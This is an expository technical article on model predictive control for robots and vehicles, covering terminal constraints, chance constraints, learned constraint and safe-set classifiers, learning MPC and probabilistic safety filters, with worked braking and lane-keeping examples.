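# Model predictive control with learned safety classifiers

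## Replanning, chance constraints and learned safety classifiers

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system by replanning at every time step. A computer uses a model of the system to find a good sequence of actions over a short window, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. The planner can handle constraints such as a speed limit or a forbidden region directly, by discarding any sequence whose predicted states break them.

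In classical model predictive control, an engineer writes down both the model and the constraints. Engineers can't specify either very accurately for a robot that works from camera images or handles cable and cloth, so researchers use neural networks instead. A learned model predicts the effects of actions, and learned classifiers score the predicted states as safe or unsafe. The model and the classifiers all make mistakes, and the calibration data may differ from what the robot encounters later. What bound can such a controller still guarantee on the probability of violating a constraint, and over what period?

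### The control loop

Let H be the number of steps in a plan and T the number of steps in an episode. At time t the controller observes the state x(t) and searches for low-cost actions u(t), …, u(t+H−1), using the model x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) to predict the resulting states. It checks that the predicted states x(t+1), …, x(t+H) satisfy the constraints, and often also that x(t+H) lies in a chosen set, called the terminal set. It then executes u(t), observes x(t+1), and plans again, either discarding the other H−1 actions or using them as a first guess for the new search. This is called receding-horizon control because the planning window moves forward at each step.

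In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a loop of this kind for robots that see only images. One network compresses each image into a vector of 32 numbers, the latent state, and another predicts how an action changes that vector. Their planner looks only 3 to 5 steps ahead in episodes of 50 to 150 steps.

A model's errors grow with the number of steps it predicts. Replanning limits this growth because each new observation replaces the predicted state with the real one.

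The drawback of replanning is that the system never carries out the whole plan that passed the check. Over an episode it executes the first action of each successive plan, and the resulting sequence is never checked as a whole. *Once upon a time step* (2023) observes that most MPC designs nevertheless enforce the constraints on the predicted plan. It points out that this is more than necessary, because the actual run satisfies the constraints if the planning problem still has a solution at every step of that run.

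When disturbances are random, it takes a separate proof to show that limits on a plan's risk also hold when the controller runs. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) gives such a proof for linear systems. The result is not obvious, because the planner works with an expected state that depends on everything observed so far. The proof splits the state into a noise part that the control cannot influence and a nominal part that the planner can restrict. This split relies on the system being linear, so it is generally not possible with a neural-network model.

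### Why a plan must end somewhere safe

A controller with a perfect model and a perfect constraint check can still fail in one way. For example, a car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so the car needs 10 m, but a wall stands 8 m ahead. The controller plans 1 s ahead, in five steps of 0.2 s, and its only constraint is that the car must not reach the wall.

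Under full braking the car covers 10 × 1 − ½ × 5 × 1² = 7.5 m in that second. It stays half a metre short of the wall, so the plan passes. But at the end of the plan the car is still moving at 5 m/s and needs another 2.5 m to stop. It will hit the wall about a tenth of a second later, at roughly 4.5 m/s, whatever the controller does. Replanning detects the problem earlier but can't prevent the collision. After one step of full braking the car is 6.1 m from the wall at 9 m/s, and the next second of braking would cover 6.5 m, so no acceptable plan remains.

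In robotics, the states from which a collision can no longer be avoided are called the region of inevitable collision. A planning textbook's section of that name describes a vehicle at 100 km/h and 2 m from a wall, and notes that the region grows dramatically with speed. A paper on automated vehicles that Matthias Althoff co-wrote concludes that a plan has to end in a set of safe states, since a collision may be unavoidable directly after the horizon.

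For the car that set is easy to write down. With d the remaining distance to the wall, the last state of the plan must satisfy

v² ≤ 2 × 5 × d.

This is a terminal constraint. The plan from 8 m out now fails, since it ends with v² = 25 and 10 × d = 5. Every other plan from there fails too, correctly, but by then it is too late to prevent a crash, so the constraint is useful only earlier in the approach. Suppose the car is 18 m from the wall, still at 10 m/s, and the goal is to arrive quickly. Coasting for a full second would leave it 8 m away, a plan that would pass without the terminal constraint but now fails because 100 > 80. Coasting for four steps and braking for one passes, since the car ends at 9 m/s with 8.1 m left, and 81 ≤ 81. The controller executes one step of coasting and replans, and the new plan has three steps of coasting and two of braking. When the car is 10 m away, all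 five steps must be braking, and the car stops at the wall.

Each metre of full braking lowers both v² and 10 × d by 10, so a car that satisfies the inequality can keep satisfying it until it stops. The states that satisfy it therefore form a control-invariant set, which means that from every state in the set, some allowed action leads to another state in it. With an exact model, a control-invariant terminal set gives recursive feasibility, so if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

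The share of the allowed region that such a set covers depends on the actuator limits. The course page *Recursive feasibility* works through a system with a position and a speed, each confined to the interval from −1 to 1, and a three-step plan. From the starting state (−1, 1), the controller runs without trouble when inputs are limited to ±0.3, but when they are limited to ±0.25, the first problem has a solution and the second has none. For the tighter limit, the page computes the largest control-invariant set, which has an area of about 2.59 out of the 4 that the constraints allow. The starting state lies just outside this set, because the highest safe speed at position −1 is 0.975.

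*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) explains why other ways to repair the fault are often unsatisfactory. A long enough horizon removes the need for a terminal set. Two seconds would be enough for the car at 10 m/s, but for most systems nobody knows the sufficient length, and planning that far ahead may take too long to compute. Requiring every plan to end at rest is safe but very restrictive, since a car that plans 1 s ahead could then never exceed 5 m/s. The control-invariant set avoids both drawbacks, but no general method computes it exactly for nonlinear systems.

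Errors in the model also carry over to the terminal constraint. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop. A controller that still assumes 5 m/s² starts to brake at 10 m, and after one step it measures 9.2 m/s with 8.08 m to go. No plan now satisfies the constraint, even with the assumed braking, because the squared speed of 84.6 exceeds the limit of 2 × 5 × 8.08 = 80.8. The measurement corrects the controller's estimate of position and speed, as replanning should, but it reveals the braking error too late for the car to stop in the distance left.

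### Three forms of chance constraint

The car's motion was deterministic, but most real systems face disturbances. Requiring a constraint to hold under every possible disturbance makes control very cautious, or impossible if the disturbances are unbounded. Designers therefore often use a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability 1 − δ. Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche, in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, mention building climate, process control and power systems as fields where a low probability of violation is often acceptable.

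The probability can refer to quite different events. A per-step constraint limits the risk at each time separately:

P(x(k) violates) ≤ δ, for each k.

A constraint on the whole plan limits the probability that anything goes wrong within the window, given the present state:

P(at least one of x(t+1), …, x(t+H) violates, given x(t)) ≤ δ.

And an episode constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong in the whole run:

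P(at least one of x(1), …, x(T) violates, given x(0)) ≤ δ.

In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) found that the literature used "joint chance constraint" for several constraints at a single step, for constraints over the plan, and for constraints over the whole mission, so they dropped the term. To interpret "95% safe" in a paper on MPC, a reader needs to know which event has the 95% probability.

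For a person standing next to the robot, the risk that matters is the risk over the whole episode. Planners usually limit the risk of each step or each plan instead, because probabilities over entire trajectories are hard to compute. Neither constraint limits the episode's risk to the same δ. A 1% risk per step would come to about 63% over 100 steps if the steps were independent. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) points out that compensating with a much smaller δ soon produces something close to a hard constraint. A constraint on each plan allows a new risk of δ every time the controller replans, which it does T times per episode.

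In that earlier paper Wang and Gros also show how to carry an episode constraint through replanning. Even a policy that meets the constraint at the start may, by bad luck, bring the system to a state from which the remaining chance of success is lower than required. The chance of success stays constant only on average over all possible runs. They therefore require each new plan to keep, from the current state, at least a fraction γ of the success probability that the previous plan would have had. The success probability of the initial plan, multiplied by all these fractions, is then a lower bound on the success probability of the episode. The previous plan always meets this requirement, so the controller always has an acceptable plan. But the argument requires every plan to extend to the end of the episode, and Wang and Gros left the fixed short window to future work.

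A year later they knew of no MPC scheme with a rigorous guarantee for a whole episode. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) now proves one for linear systems. It tightens the constraints in advance using conformal prediction, which sets error margins from held-out data. Those margins have to cover the whole run, including the steps that the last plans look ahead to.

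With learned models, the constraint that the planner enforces differs more from the safety aim. Wilcox and colleagues aim to limit the probability of a violation within the episode. Their planner applies the same limit to each predicted state separately, adds a chance constraint on the last state, and computes both probabilities inside the learned model. If the model is wrong about how a cable bends, the computed probabilities are wrong too, even when the planner satisfies both constraints.

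Some work in reinforcement learning constrains expected cost instead of the probability of a violation. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) bound the expected discounted sum of safety costs over a run. If each violating step costs 1 and there is no discount, a bound below 1 on this expected sum also bounds episode risk, by Markov's inequality. This no longer follows with a discount, because a late violation adds little to the sum.

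### Two classifiers and their errors

A controller for the car must determine whether the car has hit the wall in a predicted state and whether it can still avoid the wall from there. At 8 m and 10 m/s, the car has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Learned controllers use a constraint classifier for the first check, which scores whether a state violates a constraint, and a safe-set classifier for the second, which scores whether a state belongs to a set from which the system can stay within its constraints.

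For the car, both answers follow from a distance and a speed. An image does not give either value directly, and the planner has only a predicted latent state of the future, not an image. Wilcox and colleagues assume that the robot can tell whether its present state violates a constraint. Predicted states may be too inaccurate for the same test, so they train a network to estimate the answer from the latent state. In one of their tasks, a surgical robot guides the end of a cable past an obstacle that neither the arm nor any part of the cable may touch. The robot also has to learn from images how the rest of the cable follows when it pulls one end.

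The safe set is harder still, since it depends on everything that can happen afterwards. Wilcox and colleagues replace it with an observable set, the states from which the robot has completed its task before. Earlier methods stored such states and drew a boundary around them all or a small region around each. The time needed to test a new state then grows in proportion to the number stored, and neither approach works well with images. A classifier trained to distinguish states on successful runs from states on unsuccessful ones takes a fixed time per query. Its output also means something different from the car's inequality, because a recoverable state that the robot has never visited counts as outside the set, and one lucky success can put a dangerous state inside.

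The robot can remain outside such a set, even a good one. The terminal constraint requires only a plan that leads back to the set within H steps, and because the robot replans after one step, it can keep postponing the return. This lets it explore, but it also makes classifier errors matter at every step, because the robot relies on a way back that it has not tried.

Either classifier can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is an unsafe state that the classifier judges safe, and a false alarm is a safe state that it judges unsafe. For example, a safe-set classifier for the car might learn the right form of rule but the wrong braking power. If it uses 6 m/s² instead of 5, it accepts the car at 9 m from the wall and 10 m/s, because 10² ≤ 2 × 6 × 9 = 108. Even with full braking, the car then hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. If it uses 4 m/s², it rejects the car at 12 m and the same speed, because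 10² > 2 × 4 × 12 = 96, although the car could stop with 2 m to spare. Both braking values are wrong by 1 m/s², but the first leads to a crash while the second only makes the car slow down a little early.

When a constraint classifier misses a violation, the planner can steer straight through an obstacle and cause damage immediately. A safe-set classifier's mistake is harder to trace from a record of the run, because the damage comes some time after the controller accepted the state that made it inevitable.

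A single false alarm does little harm, but many add up to detours, slower work and unfinished tasks. Capone and colleagues describe the same trade-off for safety margins in ordinary MPC, where margins that are too loose lead to frequent violations and margins that are too tight sacrifice performance that the chance constraint would have allowed. A classifier's threshold works like such a margin, since raising the score a state needs to count as safe reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. A designer can't keep raising it indefinitely, because if false alarms rule out every plan, the controller needs a fallback, and a fallback such as braking hard in traffic may carry its own risks. A single accuracy figure describes a safety classifier poorly because it counts missed violations and false alarms equally.

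### Searching for a plan and counting failures

Classical optimisers have difficulty planning with neural-network models, so many of these controllers search by sampling. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws many action sequences from a normal distribution, predicts the result of each with the model, keeps the best, fits a new normal distribution to those, and repeats. In most of their tasks, Wilcox and colleagues draw 1,000 sequences, keep 100, and run five rounds for each action the robot executes. Sequences that break a constraint receive a large penalty, which pushes them out of the group that is kept. A related method, constrained CEM, admits only sequences whose estimated safety cost is below a threshold. Latyshev and colleagues object that it ignores errors in the cost, the value function and the model.

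To check a chance constraint, the planner also needs a probability of violation for each sequence. It estimates this by running the same actions several times through a model with random outcomes and counting violations. Each simulated run is called a particle. If the constraint classifier flags a state in 3 of 20 particles, the estimated risk at that step is 15%. Wilcox and colleagues use 20 particles, which already requires 100,000 simulated runs per executed action. With 20 particles, the estimated risk can only be a multiple of 5%, and a sequence with a true risk of 10% has about a 12% chance of showing no violation. A search for high reward among a thousand candidates will tend to find some risky sequences that showed no violation.

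## Learning model predictive control with an exact safe set

Most nonlinear systems have no known counterpart to the car's inequality, but when a system repeats the same task, we can record the states from which it has succeeded. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, used these states as the terminal set. They proved that with an exact model the controller always has an acceptable plan, and that the control cost never increases from one run to the next.

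### Stored states and stored costs

The system x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) starts every run in the same state and must reach a goal state where it can stay. Each step has a cost h(x, u), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Rosolia and Borrelli number the runs j = 0, 1, 2, … and treat each as infinitely long to simplify the mathematics.

After run j, the sampled safe set S(j) contains every state that the system visited in its successful runs so far. Each stored state x has a terminal cost Q(x), the recorded cost of finishing the task from there. If several runs passed through the same state, Q(x) is the lowest of their costs. At step t of run j, the controller minimises

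h(x(t), u(t)) + … + h(x(t+H−1), u(t+H−1)) + Q(x(t+H))

over plans that satisfy the constraints and end in S(j−1).

For example, suppose a cart starts at rest 6 m from a wall and must stop exactly at it. In each one-second step, the cart moves at its current speed, and then the controller can change that speed by at most 1 m/s. Each step has a cost of 1. On the first run, the cart never exceeds 1 m/s. Its states, written as (distance, speed), are (6,0), (6,1), (5,1), (4,1), (3,1), (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0), with stored costs from 7 down to 0.

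On the second run the controller plans three steps ahead. Accelerating all the way would bring the cart to (3,3), too fast to stop in time, and the controller rejects this plan because (3,3) is not in the set. The best acceptable plan is (6,1), (5,2), (3,1), which takes 3 steps plus the 3 stored for (3,1). The controller executes the first action and replans from (6,1). It now finds (5,2), (3,2), (1,1), which takes 3 steps plus the 1 stored for (1,1). The cart arrives in five steps, the fewest possible, compared with seven on the first run. It passes through (5,2) and (3,2), which the first run never visited, so the set grows to include them.

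### Why an acceptable plan always exists

The proof of recursive feasibility is an induction over the steps of a run. At step 0, the first H actions of run 0 form an acceptable plan. They begin at the common starting state, they satisfied the constraints when the system carried them out, and they end in a stored state, which is still in the set because stored states are never removed.

Now suppose that the controller has an acceptable plan u(t), …, u(t+H−1) at step t, and let z be its last state. Since z is in the sampled safe set, the system visited it in an earlier successful run. Let v be the action recorded there and z′ the state that followed, which is also in the set. If several runs visited z, take the cheapest. The controller executes u(t) and drops it from the plan. For step t+1, consider the rest of the plan with the recorded action appended:

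u(t+1), …, u(t+H−1), v.

The model is exact, so the system is now in the state that the plan predicted, and the remaining H−1 actions lead through the other predicted states to z. Those states passed the constraint check at step t. The system is deterministic, so v again leads from z to z′, which satisfied the constraints in the earlier run and lies in the set. The new sequence is therefore acceptable, and by induction an acceptable plan exists at every step.

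For the cart, the first plan ended at (3,1), where the recorded action was to keep the speed, so the sequence (5,2), (3,1), (2,1) was available at the second step, although the optimiser found a better one. Every state the system enters was the first predicted state of an acceptable plan, so the system never violates a constraint, and per-step risk and episode risk are both zero.

### Why cost does not rise

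Let V(t) be the cost of the best plan at step t. The sequence with the appended action costs

V(t) − h(x(t), u(t)) − Q(z) + h(z, v) + Q(z′).

Q(z) equals h(z, v) plus the recorded cost from z′ onward, and Q(z′) is no larger than that recorded cost. The last three terms therefore add up to zero or less. The best plan at t+1 costs no more than this sequence, so

V(t+1) ≤ V(t) − h(x(t), u(t)).

Adding this up over the run shows that its total cost J(j) is at most V(0). The first H steps of the previous run also form an acceptable plan, whose cost including the terminal cost is at most J(j−1). Together,

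J(j) ≤ V(0) ≤ J(j−1).

For the cart, these numbers are 5, 6 and 7. V keeps decreasing until the system reaches the goal, so each run also succeeds and its states can be added to the set.

Even if the cost never rises from one run to the next, it may settle above the optimum. Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the limit is optimal, but only for strictly convex problems that meet further technical conditions. In their simulation of a car that drives around an obstacle, the first run took 39 steps, the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, and later runs also took 16. A standard solver started from the final trajectory found no improvement, which confirms that the trajectory is locally optimal.

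Requiring each plan to end exactly at a stored state makes the planning problem hard to solve. For a linear system with convex constraints and costs, the controller can instead use the convex hull of the stored states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The guarantees still hold because applying the same weighted average of the recorded actions leads to the same weighted average of the next states. Nonlinear systems don't have this property, and Rosolia and Borrelli note that the guarantees are generally lost for them, although they cite a racing controller that used the hull successfully.

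### Where the proof needs each assumption

If the model is wrong, the first action takes the system to a different state than the plan predicted. From there the remaining actions generally miss z, so the recorded action v no longer applies. In one simulation, the controller had to estimate the car's acceleration limit, starting with an estimate of a quarter of the true value. It identified the limit over seven runs and again reached the goal in 16 steps, but the proof doesn't cover the runs in which the estimate was still wrong.

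Random disturbances break the same line, and also the claim that v leads from z to z′ again, since the disturbance may differ.

If the constraint check misses violations, the induction still holds as long as the stored states pass the same check, but an acceptable plan may lead through an obstacle. False alarms can break the induction. For example, if engineers retrain a constraint classifier between runs and it wrongly flags z′ as a violation, the sequence that ends there is no longer acceptable.

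Without a successful first run, the safe set is empty and the controller has no plan at step 0. Rosolia and Borrelli consider the assumption of a successful first run mild in many applications. For example, a race car can first follow the track very slowly. The same line of the proof also fails if a later run starts somewhere else, because the first actions of run 0 then don't apply.

### Linear systems with bounded disturbances

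Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, recovered recursive feasibility for systems of the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where the designer knows A and B exactly and the random disturbance w(t) always stays within a known bounded set. Their controller plans a policy instead of a fixed action sequence, so later actions can respond to the disturbances that have occurred by then. After each run it stores all the states that its planned policies could have reached under any allowed disturbance, not only the states that the system happened to visit. The convex hull of these states and the previous safe set is control-invariant whatever the disturbance does. The first safe set is a region around the goal, possibly very small, in which a known linear feedback law keeps the system.

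The proof again drops the executed step and appends a stored one, but the appended step now uses a policy that takes a weighted average of stored actions. This policy may not belong to the class that the planner normally optimises over, so the controller solves H+1 versions of the planning problem, each switching to the stored policy at a different step, and uses the solution with the lowest objective value.

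If the first planning problem of a run has a solution, all later ones do too, and the system satisfies every constraint for every allowed disturbance. Rosolia and colleagues also prove that the system approaches the goal region to within a distance that depends on the size of the disturbances. Their bound on cost covers only a run without disturbances. The number of corner points to store grows exponentially with H, and in their two-dimensional example with H = 3, a decision took 4.6 s on average.

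Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, prove that the worst-case cost doesn't rise between runs that start in the same state. This proof, too, requires the exact sets of reachable states. To reduce computation, they approximate these sets by the convex hull of simulated runs, and the resulting safe set is no longer control-invariant. When they built the set from 100 simulated runs, about 3.6% of the states in 1,000 further simulated runs fell outside it. When they built it from 1,000 runs, about 0.3% did. Both rates are per state, not per run. Leaving the set does not in itself violate a constraint, but the proof then no longer guarantees a feasible next plan. Rosolia and Borrelli left a bound on these rates to future work.

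*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaces the stored states with a density estimate. It reports that proofs exist for known deterministic nonlinear systems and for linear systems with random disturbances. Neither case covers a robot with a learned, noisy, nonlinear model.

### Constraints estimated from each run

In *Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC*, Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli (2020) keep the linear system with known matrices and bounded disturbances but give the controller only some of the constraints. Their example is a robot that plays kendama, a cup-and-ball game, next to a wall it doesn't know about. They assume that the allowed region is convex with flat sides, and that the planning problem would always have a solution if the controller knew this region. They also assume that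 after each run, a perfect classifier labels every visited state as allowed or forbidden. The controller learns where the boundary is partly by crossing it, so they have it learn in a simulator.

The first run uses only the known constraints. After each run with a violation, the method fits a support vector machine to all labelled states. This standard classifier draws a boundary between two groups of points. The method then turns the side judged safe into a convex region with flat faces, and the next run has to stay inside that region for every allowed disturbance. The estimated region may still include forbidden states.

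Bujarbaruah and colleagues count a run as failed if any of its states violates a true constraint, so they bound episode risk. The controller keeps one estimate fixed and has to complete N runs in a row without a failure, where

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1−ε)).

The probability of failure in each later run is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. If the controller had a failure probability above ε, it would complete N independent runs without failure with a probability below (1−ε)^N, which the formula makes at most β. For 99% confidence, a risk limit of 5% requires 90 successful runs, 1% requires 459, and 0.1% requires 4,603.

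This argument doesn't depend on the support vector machine being accurate, or even on the system being linear. It would also apply to a controller with neural networks, as long as the controller, the starting state and the distribution of disturbances stay the same. Any update to the estimate restarts the count. The confidence also applies only to a single estimate. If the method tests k estimates before one passes, the same reasoning shows only that the chance of accepting an unsafe one is at most kβ.

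For applications that cannot accept any failures, Bujarbaruah and colleagues use the convex hull of the visited states labelled "allowed" and the origin, which they assume is allowed. This hull lies inside the true allowed region because that region is convex. Once the planning problem has a solution with the hull as its constraint set, the system stays inside the hull under every allowed disturbance, so later runs add nothing to the hull and the probability of failure is exactly zero. No formula gives the number of runs this takes. Each run can only enlarge the hull, and until it is large enough, the controller keeps using the support vector machine's estimate and may fail. A single forbidden state labelled as allowed would invalidate the guarantee.

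In the numerical example, a system with a position and a speed starts at (−15, 15) and takes 10 steps toward (5, 0), planning four steps ahead. Position plus speed and position minus speed must each be at most 5, but the controller is not given these constraints. The target lies where the two constraint boundaries meet, so minimizing the cost function drives the system toward the forbidden region. For each final estimate, Bujarbaruah and colleagues simulated 100 runs with random disturbances.

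| Constraint estimate | Risk limit ε | First run with the final estimate | Failed runs out of 100 | Average cost relative to known constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Support vector machine | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Support vector machine | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.93 |

The measured failure rates of 1% and 4% are far below the limits of 30% and 50% because a short series of successes can rule out only high risks. With the support vector machine, the controller achieved a lower cost than a controller given the true constraints. Both regions estimated by the support vector machine extend past the true boundary, so the system can take lower-cost paths that violate the real constraints.

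## A safety certificate whose chance constraint holds in closed loop

The robust proofs for linear systems assume that disturbances stay within a known bounded set. Engineers often model gusts and other noise with a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a large enough gust will eventually exceed any safety margin. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) allows the margin to be exceeded at a stated rate and proves that this rate holds when the controller runs.

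The method adds a filter to a learned controller. The controller proposes an action, and the filter changes it only as much as necessary to keep a safe plan available. This separates safety from performance, which often needs a longer planning horizon. For example, a plan covering a few seconds is enough to check that a car can brake to a low speed, but comfortable driving requires looking further ahead.

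### The parts of the filter

The real system follows

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + model error + noise.

Alongside the real state x(k), the filter keeps a nominal state z(k), which shows where the system would be without model error or noise:

z(k+1) = A z(k) + B v(k).

Here v(k) is the nominal action. The two states start equal and then drift apart by e(k) = x(k) − z(k). To pull the real state back, the filter adds a feedback term with a fixed matrix K:

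u(k) = v(k) + K e(k).

Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

e(k+1) = (A + BK) e(k) + model error + noise.

The nominal action v cancels out, so the error e(k) obeys the same linear equation whatever the planner chooses. A designer can therefore bound the error's distribution before the first run, using a probabilistic reachable set that contains e(k) with at least a chosen probability at each step k.

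For example, suppose a car must stay within 1 m of the centre of its road. The model is exact, the feedback halves the sideways error at every step, and the noise adds a normally distributed push with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The variance of the sideways error then approaches 0.2² / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.053 m², a standard deviation of 0.23 m. An interval of ±0.45 m contains the error with 95% probability.

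The filter subtracts this set from the real constraints to get tightened constraints for the nominal state. The nominal car must stay within 0.55 m of the centre, so that an error of up to 0.45 m still leaves the real car within 1 m. The action limits shrink too, to leave some of the steering for the feedback. The nominal plan must also end in a control-invariant set inside the tightened constraints, and an ordinary one is enough because the nominal system has no noise.

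If the learned controller proposes action a(k), the filter minimises

‖a(k) − v(k) − K(x(k) − z(k))‖

over all nominal plans of H steps that start at z(k), satisfy the tightened constraints and end in the terminal set. When the minimum is zero, the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise the system receives the closest action for which a safe plan exists.

### The theorem and its proof

Wabersich and colleagues prove that if this problem has a solution at the first step, with z(0) = x(0), then the real state and the action each satisfy their constraints with at least the chosen probability at every later step, whatever the learned controller proposes.

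The proof depends on the filter starting its plan at step k+1 from the nominal state that the plan at step k predicted, rather than from the measured state. Noise does not affect this nominal state, so the nominal system behaves like a deterministic system with an exact model, and dropping the executed action and appending one from the terminal set always yields another acceptable plan. The nominal state z(k) therefore always satisfies the tightened constraints. The error e(k) lies in its reachable set with the chosen probability, and whenever it does, the state x(k) = z(k) + e(k) satisfies the real constraints.

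The measurement affects only the filter's objective and the feedback, not which plans are acceptable. If a gust pushes the car to 0.9 m while the nominal car is at 0.5 m, the next nominal plan still continues from 0.5 m, and the feedback halves the 0.4 m error.

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, had introduced this rule for an MPC that performs a task itself. The MPC's objective function depends on the measured state, so disturbances still affect the nominal path indirectly. *LQG for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) extends the proof to systems where the controller must estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a linear model.

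### What a reset to the measurement changes

Most MPC schemes restart every plan from the latest measurement. In the example, the plan would then start at 0.9 m, outside the tightened limit of 0.55 m, and the problem would have no solution. With unbounded noise, this eventually happens under any fixed margin.

A controller always has a plan if it resets the nominal state to the measurement when that gives an acceptable plan and carries the nominal state forward when it doesn't. But the error then no longer follows its linear equation, because the noise determines when resets happen.

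A small example shows the harm this can do. At each step the car is equally likely to be pushed 10 cm towards the edge of the road or 10 cm away from it. The feedback again halves the existing error, and the task rewards driving as close to the edge as the margin allows. If the controller always carries the nominal state forward, there are eight equally likely errors after three steps. One is 17.5 cm towards the edge, and none of the others is more than 12.5 cm towards it. A margin of 12.5 cm at the third step therefore limits the risk of crossing the edge at that step to one in eight.

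Now the controller resets whenever it can. The reset succeeds when the car is farther from the edge than planned, and the new plan heads straight back to the margin. If the car is closer to the edge than planned, the reset fails and the error stays. Pushes away from the edge can therefore no longer offset later pushes towards it. After one push away from the edge and then two towards it, the error is 15 cm, instead of 12.5 cm without resets. Two of the eight cases now exceed the margin, which doubles the risk to one in four.

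Hewing and colleagues note that a proof for this mixed rule exists only for independent disturbances with a single-peaked distribution and for symmetric reachable sets. The disturbance distribution in the example has two peaks and the limit is on one side, so the proof does not cover it. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) still uses the mixed rule, falling back on the carried-forward state whenever the measured one is infeasible, and its proof tracks the steps since the last successful reset.

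The difficulty disappears if disturbances are bounded. The method in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) replans from every measured state and accounts for all disturbances in a known bounded set. If no new plan exists, the last one still leads to the safe set because it already accounted for every possible disturbance.

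Carrying the nominal state forward has its own drawback when the model is wrong. Hewing and colleagues simulated a system with a position and a speed, in which the speed was allowed to exceed its limit with at most 20% probability at any step. They ran each controller 1,000 times for 100 steps and recorded the violation rate at the worst step. Then they cut the actuator's strength to a fifth without updating the controllers.

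| Start of each plan | Worst rate, correct model | Worst rate, weak actuator | Average cost, weak actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward, cost ignores the measurement | 10.3% | 21.7% | 130 |
| Carried forward, cost uses the measurement | 8.0% | 19.8% | 91 |
| Measurement when feasible, otherwise carried forward | 6.9% | 11.0% | 146 |
| Carried forward, with a penalty on predicted violations | not reported | 11.3% | 117 |

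With the correct model, all three controllers stay well below 20%, plausibly because the margin covers errors in both directions, while only errors in one direction can push a system near its upper limit past it. With the weak actuator, the carried-forward state describes a system that responds five times as strongly as the real one, and the worst violation rate more than doubles. The mixed rule does better because the measurement also affects its constraints. The penalty in the last row provides most of this benefit, and the theorem still holds for a correct model. Since a learned model will always be somewhat wrong, a designer who wants the proof has good reason to add such a penalty.

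### Which probability the theorem bounds

The theorem bounds the risk at each step as calculated at the start of the run, but the risk calculated from a state reached later can be higher. With the car at 0.9 m and the nominal car staying at 0.5 m, the expected position at the next step is 0.7 m, and there is about a 7% chance of a push of more than 0.3 m, which takes the car off the road. Calculated from a much earlier step, the risk with the nominal car at 0.5 m was about 1.5%. Hewing and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker requirement of limiting risk only as calculated from the start, because applying the limit again from each current state makes the controller overly cautious and often leaves it without a plan.

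The theorem gives no useful limit on the risk over a whole episode. In the car simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, the probability level is 98% and an episode lasts 60 steps, so the risks permitted at each step add up to 60 × 2% = 120%.

To guarantee an episode risk of 5% by the same addition, the designer would have to allow only 0.083% per step. For a single normally distributed error, that widens the margin from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations. The wider margin may be acceptable, but calculating it this way assumes that the distribution is normal even in its far tail. Wabersich and colleagues designed their filter from a 30-second recording with a step of 0.1 s, and 300 steps are too few to confirm the rate of an event that should occur once in 1,200 steps.

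The 98% also combines two kinds of risk. Wabersich and colleagues split the error into a part due to the model and a part due to noise, and multiply the two probability levels, which a designer might set at 99% each. The noise is new at every step, but whether the model is within its assumed error stays the same for the whole run and every later run. In the 1% of cases where it isn't, the filter's guarantee fails throughout, and repeating the task doesn't average this out.

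### From recorded data to a filter

To build the error set, Wabersich and colleagues fit a linear model by Bayesian regression, which gives a probability distribution over the coefficients in A and B. They take a region that contains the true coefficients with the chosen probability and compute the largest prediction error that any coefficients in it could cause. From this bound they derive a set that the model part of the error never leaves, then add a reachable set for the noise.

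The size of the noise set depends strongly on what the designer knows about the noise. If the noise is normal, ±1.96 standard deviations cover 95% of it in one dimension. If the designer knows only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality requires ±4.5 standard deviations. In the road example, this would increase the margin from 0.45 m to 1.03 m, which is more than the distance from the centre to the edge, so no plan would pass.

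The derivation also assumes that the model error stays bounded outside a region somewhat larger than the allowed one, which Wabersich and colleagues call a practical assumption. They need it because the error of a linear model grows with distance from the origin, and unbounded noise can in principle push the state any distance.

The filter can start with a single point as its terminal set and, as it runs, add the convex hull of nominal states from earlier solutions. This works for the same reason that Rosolia and Borrelli could use the convex hull of stored states in linear systems.

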